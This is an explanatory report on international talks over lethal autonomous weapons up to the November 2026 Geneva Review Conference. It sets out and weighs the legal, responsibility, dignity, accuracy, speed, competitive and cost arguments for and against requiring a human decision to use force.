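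Türkiye's statement before the adoption shows how broadly the new wording can be read. Türkiye said the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits a person had authorised earlier. Under that reading, the submarine outside the port could satisfy the wording with a single set of orders given before it left.

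In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result" when he presented it to the committee preparing the convention's review, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements still include a shared definition, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and human accountability. Austria told the same meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and had lost important paragraphs, but that it was a solid enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

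### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and overran into the early hours of 21 November. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The legal news site Jurist reports that they told the experts to "elaborate" an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, and put off deciding whether the instrument would be binding until the drafting ends.

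The verb was a compromise. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Switzerland called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down".

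The United States preferred voluntary rules. This fits its domestic approach, where the Pentagon wrote the directive and can change it without other countries' consent. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It regards human control as important, but told the preparatory meeting in September that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. A state could then describe almost any arrangement as human control, including one in which a person orders a launch and then has no contact with the weapon for weeks. Both countries can accept the phrase "control and human judgement" more easily than a treaty that defines it.

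Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol to the convention. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. China and Britain took less definite positions at that meeting. Both welcomed the experts' report and wanted a new mandate that everyone could accept.

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on the side of a treaty. Its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* calls them all supporters in the headline, while Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the coalition also gives a worldwide figure of 130 countries. That figure must include countries outside the convention, because it exceeds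 the convention's entire membership.

By early September, more than 70 states had accepted the experts' draft as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That draft contained neither of the ICRC's two additional rules, so a government could support a binding treaty and still oppose a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

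Stop Killer Robots counts about a dozen states that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons, including the United States, Russia and Israel, which have some of the most advanced military drones. The treaty's supporters could negotiate without them, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and several members bordering Russia have left it since 2025 because they feared an attack. A separate treaty could contain stricter rules on human control, but it would not bind the states that stayed out. Russia has said that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive.

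## Arguments over requiring a human decision to use force

Governments that disagree about a treaty on autonomous weapons often disagree about the more basic question of whether a person needs to make the decision to attack. The arguments on both sides are easiest to test against a strict rule that a person must approve each attack before it happens, though few people defend exactly that rule. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded Stop Killer Robots, for example, asks for meaningful human control and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Some arguments for a human decision support the strict rule, while others support only limits that a commander sets in advance.

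### The legal argument

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard law clinic, makes this case:

1. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.
2. Fighters often wear no uniform, so distinguishing them from civilians means recognising their intentions. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that the law demands less than this. Soldiers who want to surrender must show it clearly, and software can recognise raised hands.
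3. Weighing harm against advantage takes human judgement, especially in situations nobody foresaw. Wood's reply is that the commander does the weighing before launching the weapon.
4. Software lacks these abilities and will probably never have them.
5. Weapons that choose their own targets would therefore kill unlawfully.

In Wood's view, the law governs attacks and the people who order them, not weapons. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, had similarly objected that an earlier Human Rights Watch report blurred the difference between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and unlawful uses of lawful weapons. For example, an autonomous anti-tank weapon may be lawful in open country but unlawful beside a building site, where it could mistake an excavator for a tank.

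Wood gives the example of an enemy headquarters in a city, where five to ten civilians work alongside the soldiers. The target is so important that the law would tolerate up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and rifles would kill all the soldiers, but it would also kill three to five civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too. The attacker would even have to choose the drone, since the law requires attackers to minimise harm to civilians.

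Wood's conclusion follows if the attacker can choose only between the bomb and a drone that fires by itself. But suppose the same drone could send pictures to an operator who approves each shot and catches half of the drone's mistakes. It would then kill about two civilians, and the duty that ruled out the bomb would also rule out letting the drone fire by itself. By Wood's reasoning, existing law may already require a human decision wherever the communications link works and a person catches errors that the software misses.

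Wood is less convincing about wounded soldiers. The law protects anyone an attacker should recognise as unable to fight, given the information reasonably available. An infantryman clearing a trench must therefore notice more than the pilot of a fast jet. This seems to let an army reduce its duties by buying weapons with poor cameras. The duty to choose the less harmful weapon guards against that, but only if the army also owns a better weapon.

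There is little public evidence on how well autonomous weapons distinguish civilians from fighters. Human Rights Watch relies partly on the record of software that recommends targets to people, though it accepts that this software is not an autonomous weapon because a person still decides. Some of the software locates targets by their phones, but phone-mast data give only a rough position and cannot show for certain who is carrying the phone. A human decision does not guarantee a lawful attack. People choose a cruise missile's target before launch, and according to Common Dreams, an American cruise missile strike on a school in Iran killed 155 children and staff.

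### The responsibility argument

In *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced artificial intelligence. It deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try for the crime:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. It would be unfair to blame the programmers, because a weapon that learns from experience may do things they could neither predict nor control.
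3. It would be unfair to blame the commander if the weapon really chose its own target. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, reply that people who arm an agent they know to be unreliable are responsible for what it does.
4. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller use the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is clearly responsible for the killings those children committed. Similarly, an adult who lets a learner drive alone is negligent.

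Simpson and Müller have the stronger argument, because a commander can be responsible for the risk of using a weapon without controlling every choice it makes. Champagne and Tonkens instead suggest, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance. That would ensure that somebody answers for the deaths, but it does not remove Sparrow's worry that the person may not deserve the blame.

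Sparrow's argument is also narrower than its reputation. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons are like artillery, whose commander is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He is concerned with future machines that have something like their own reasons for acting, which a drone trained to recognise tanks does not have. He also grants that requiring human approval would avoid the problem "in the short-to-medium term", but adds that a pilot who relies on a computer's identification raises the same question of responsibility. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado relied on such an identification.

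Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may be nobody's fault. Engineers design a bridge to withstand specified conditions, and if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, no one is to blame. A government could similarly specify how often a weapon may attack the wrong target. If the limit were one wrong attack in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 realistic attacks without a mistake to be 95% confident that the weapon met it, and they might have to repeat the tests after a major software update.

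There seems to have been no trial over an autonomous weapon's mistake. The nearest evidence comes from the fatal crash of a self-driving Uber in Tempe. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Requiring an operator to approve each attack could likewise put the blame on the operator instead of the weapon's designers, even if the operator had only a few seconds to decide and a misleading screen.

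### The dignity argument

Human Rights Watch also objects to autonomous weapons on grounds that do not depend on how well they work:

1. Every person has inherent worth.
2. A killing respects that worth only if whoever decides on it understands the value of a life. Critics reply that shells and mines understand nothing either.
3. Software cannot understand this. It reduces people to data and has no compassion to restrain it.
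4. It is therefore wrong to let software decide to kill someone, even if it never makes a mistake.

Sparrow later argued in *Robots and Respect* that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) calls the difference between these weapons and accepted ones "illusory".

Comparing autonomous weapons with mines does not help critics of the dignity argument much, because someone who makes that argument can condemn both. Sparrow had already criticised anti-personnel mines in 2007, on the grounds that nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. Artillery is a harder case, because a gunner who shells a wood for ten minutes does not know who is in it. A drone that searches the wood for ten minutes and attacks anyone with a rifle also acts on a person's decision about place and time, and it may kill fewer people.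 Human Rights Watch objects that developers settle the drone's criteria long before anyone's life is at stake. This objection supports keeping missions short and tightly defined more strongly than it supports requiring approval for each attack.

The argument also fits poorly with a rule that bans autonomous attacks on people but allows them on tanks, since destroying a tank usually kills its crew. One could answer that the crew die because they are in a military vehicle, not because a camera matched their bodies to a description. The argument does not apply to weapons that shoot down missiles or uncrewed vehicles.

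Battlefield evidence could show whether people bring compassion to the decision to use force, though not whether a machine's decision violates dignity. Human Rights Watch cites a retired US Army Ranger's finding that most men strongly resist killing. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues for autonomous weapons, cites similar research, including wartime interviews in which only 15% of 400 American soldiers had fired at the enemy. Historians have since questioned how the interviewer reached that figure. Neither finding covers people who approve attacks from a console, and Arkin warns that distance can numb them to the killing. If he is right, requiring a remote operator's approval may add less compassion than Human Rights Watch hopes.

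### The accuracy argument

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argues that machines could eventually protect civilians better than soldiers do:

1. Soldiers sometimes harm civilians out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge.
2. Machines need no such emotions and do not have to protect themselves, so they can hold fire when a target is uncertain. But a remote operator is not in danger either, and can also afford to wait.
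3. Machines may come to have better sensors than people and to combine information faster.
4. They could therefore obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Human Rights Watch replies that they would also lack the compassion that stops people from killing.
5. Using them would then save civilian lives.

Arkin bases his first premise on a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Seventeen percent agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment.

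The survey is good evidence that anger and combat stress affect how troops behave. But most of its findings concern troops on the ground, who were in danger and in daily contact with civilians. Taking the crew out of a vehicle removes much of that danger while leaving the decision to fire with a person. Better sensors can also help a human operator, so several of Arkin's reasons support uncrewed vehicles more than they support autonomous attacks.

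Software making fewer mistakes than soldiers would not be a reason to drop human approval. If operators can reject attacks but not add any, they cannot increase the number of wrongful attacks. Suppose the software would wrongly attack five of every 1,000 civilian vehicles it sees. An operator who catches two of those mistakes reduces the number to three, and one who approves everything leaves it at five. The important exception is that designers may make the software less careful because they expect the operator to catch its errors, as Uber did with its test car's brakes.

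Requiring human approval makes an army miss targets. In the West Point experiment, cadets rejected correct advice from an AI system 44% of the time. If operators in combat rejected justified attacks at that rate, the enemy forces that survived might go on to kill civilians.

Arkin's claims are more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he expects machines to outperform soldiers "but not soon and not easily". He would limit them to narrow situations in wars between states, and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He counted recognising wounded soldiers among the unsolved problems.

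The war in Ukraine has produced stronger evidence that software hits targets than that it spares civilians. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), which reported the sharp rise in hit rates when software steers the final approach, cautions that precision is "not very high" because Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", not at an exact point. A strike that lands a few metres from a trench may count as a success, but the same error on a village street could kill civilians. Hit rates therefore cannot test Arkin's claim. Testing it would require an army to record every civilian harmed in similar attacks with and without human approval.

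### The speed argument

Arkin quotes a military writer's prediction that future weapons will be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct. The argument is short:

1. Some weapons reach their target within seconds of being detected.
2. A person cannot understand what is happening and make a decision in that time.
3. The defender must therefore let software fire without approval. The best reply is that a person can make the decision earlier, by switching the defence on and limiting what it may shoot at.

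The strongest argument against requiring an operator to approve every shot is that there may not be enough time, which simple arithmetic can show. If fifty drones reach a ship within two minutes, an operator who needs five seconds for each has time for only 24 decisions. Navies have run automatic guns such as the Phalanx within preset limits for decades, and that experience supports the argument as it applies to ship defence.

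The argument about speed applies much less to attacks on the ground, where the attacker usually chooses the moment. CSIS reports that the range at which Ukrainian software recognises targets in combat has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km. At 100 km an hour, a drone takes 11 seconds to cover 300 metres and 36 seconds to cover a kilometre. Better software has therefore given operators more time to approve a target, provided the link still works. In Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), a report from Radio Svoboda, a soldier says the software can detect a target a kilometre away that its user cannot see. The user then has time to decide, but may have little information beyond the software's label.

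### The competitive argument

Sparrow predicted in 2007 that armies would come under pressure to drop human approval. People who oppose the requirement use much the same reasoning:

1. Approval needs time and a working link, and an enemy can jam the link.
2. Weapons that wait for approval will therefore lose to weapons that do not. But a weapon can wait for a person to choose its target and then finish the attack without a link.
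3. Once one country has weapons that do not wait, others will have a strong reason to follow. Simpson and Müller reply that most countries agreed to give up anti-personnel mines.
4. A country that insists on approval therefore risks defeat for the sake of a rule its enemies will ignore.

The war in Ukraine has made the argument more urgent. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes how the war is accelerating competition to develop these weapons. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks how a country at war should balance survival and ethics.

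Most of the autonomy known to be in use in Ukraine helps a drone reach its target rather than choose it. "What exists now is task-level autonomy," a Ukrainian drone programmer told Euromaidan Press in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, giving tracking and guidance in the final approach as examples. Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reports that Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, said in 2025 that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes how the use of AI-guided drones has kept growing since. But in September 2026 the news agency УНН judged in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* that the technology still could not fully replace the operator.

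A few drones reportedly choose their own targets, including Russia's V2U. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) summarises a New Scientist article about a Ukrainian experiment near Bakhmut. The developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi said the drones lost contact after entering a set area, then found and attacked targets by themselves. Destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers were found there afterwards.

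This evidence is weak because it comes from one developer and the dates do not quite fit. The article places the test about two years earlier, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but the counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023. Wreckage on an active battlefield may have other causes, and it does not show whether the drones attacked anything they should not have. The technology had not become widely used, which suggests that letting drones choose their own targets did not give a decisive advantage, but the army may also have been waiting for more reliable software.

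Simpson and Müller's reply based on the landmine treaty is weaker now that several countries near Russia have left the treaty. A rule requiring human approval would also be harder to verify than a ban on landmines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a software update could remove the approval step from thousands of drones overnight. An agreement looks unlikely in any case. At the Geneva conference in November 2026, Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate", according to Løvold in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

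The argument that armies need autonomy to compete is convincing for navigation and the final approach, where the advantage is large, but unproven for choosing targets. Even if giving up the human decision did help an army win, that would not show that doing so is lawful or fair.

### What approval would cost

The economic argument against requiring human approval resembles the case for reducing crews. If every vehicle needs a person, the number of trained people limits the number of vehicles. A side that doesn't require approval can operate more vehicles for the same wages.

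Steering a drone takes an operator's attention for the whole flight. Approving attacks takes much less time, because an armed drone may fly for many hours without finding anything to attack. Published staffing figures for armed drones generally combine the two kinds of work, so the following comparison relies on assumed numbers rather than evidence.

Suppose an air force keeps 100 armed drones in the air, and each proposes an attack once every 20 hours. The fleet then produces five requests an hour, and each request goes to a team of two people, who are each paid $60 an hour. If a decision takes ten minutes on average, three teams can handle the requests, and only about 6% have to wait. If a team must instead watch each target for three hours before deciding, the fleet needs about twenty teams.

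| | One operator steers each drone | Teams approve attacks, 10 minutes each | Teams approve attacks, 3 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on duty | 100 | 6 | 40 |
| People employed to fill those posts all year | About 500 | About 30 | About 200 |
| Cost per drone-hour | $60 | $3.60 | $24 |

Compared with having people steer, letting software steer while people approve attacks saves 94% of the labour if decisions are quick and 60% if they are slow. A rule that required careful decisions would therefore take several times as much labour as one that required only a click.

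Averages understate the staff needed when many attacks happen at once. If 500 drones arrived over their targets within the same ten minutes and each decision took one minute, the air force would need 50 two-person teams. Approval therefore limits how many attacks the air force can make at once, not how many drones it can fly. Commanders can raise the limit by approving fixed targets before launch or by approving a group of vehicles together.

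Lost links could cost far more than wages. A ten-minute decision costs $72 in labour, including the time teams spend waiting for requests. Suppose the drones are one-way weapons that cost $35,000 each, and jamming wastes a tenth of them by blocking approval. The air force then needs 1.11 drones for every attack it completes, which adds about $3,900 to the cost of each attack. If jamming wastes 60%, it needs 2.5 drones per attack, and the extra cost rises to $52,500.

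If the link failed, a reusable drone could fly home, and any drone could finish its attack if a person had already chosen the target. The requirement is therefore a small burden for an army with reliable links but a large one for an army that faces heavy jamming and hunts mostly moving targets. Saving the wages of the people who approve attacks is a poor reason to drop it.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

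Better evidence could settle some of these disputes, but not all of them.

| Argument | What evidence could settle | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | How often software and people mistake civilians for targets in the same conditions | How much civilian harm a military advantage justifies |
| Responsibility | Whether tests can predict a weapon's mistakes | Whether it is fair to punish a commander who took a careful risk |
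| Dignity | Whether operators think about the people they are about to kill | Whether it matters who or what decides, if the same people die |
| Accuracy | Whether removing human approval leads to more or fewer civilian deaths | How many missed targets are worth one civilian life |
| Speed | How much time people need to judge a threat | How much danger a crew should accept to avoid shooting down an airliner |
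| Competitive | Whether weapons that choose their own targets win battles | Whether a country fighting for survival may break a rule its enemy ignores |

One difference between the two kinds of dispute is whether evidence could change someone's mind. Arkin's case depends on machines harming fewer civilians than soldiers do, so a large, honest trial could refute it. Such a trial could also weaken Human Rights Watch's legal argument, but not its dignity argument, which would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

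Suppose a trial found that soldiers wrongly attacked ten civilian vehicles in every 1,000 they saw, and that software choosing targets by itself attacked six. Someone who still preferred the soldiers on grounds of dignity would have to accept four more wrongful attacks per 1,000 vehicles. Supporters of the software would have to answer Sparrow's point that the families of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why.
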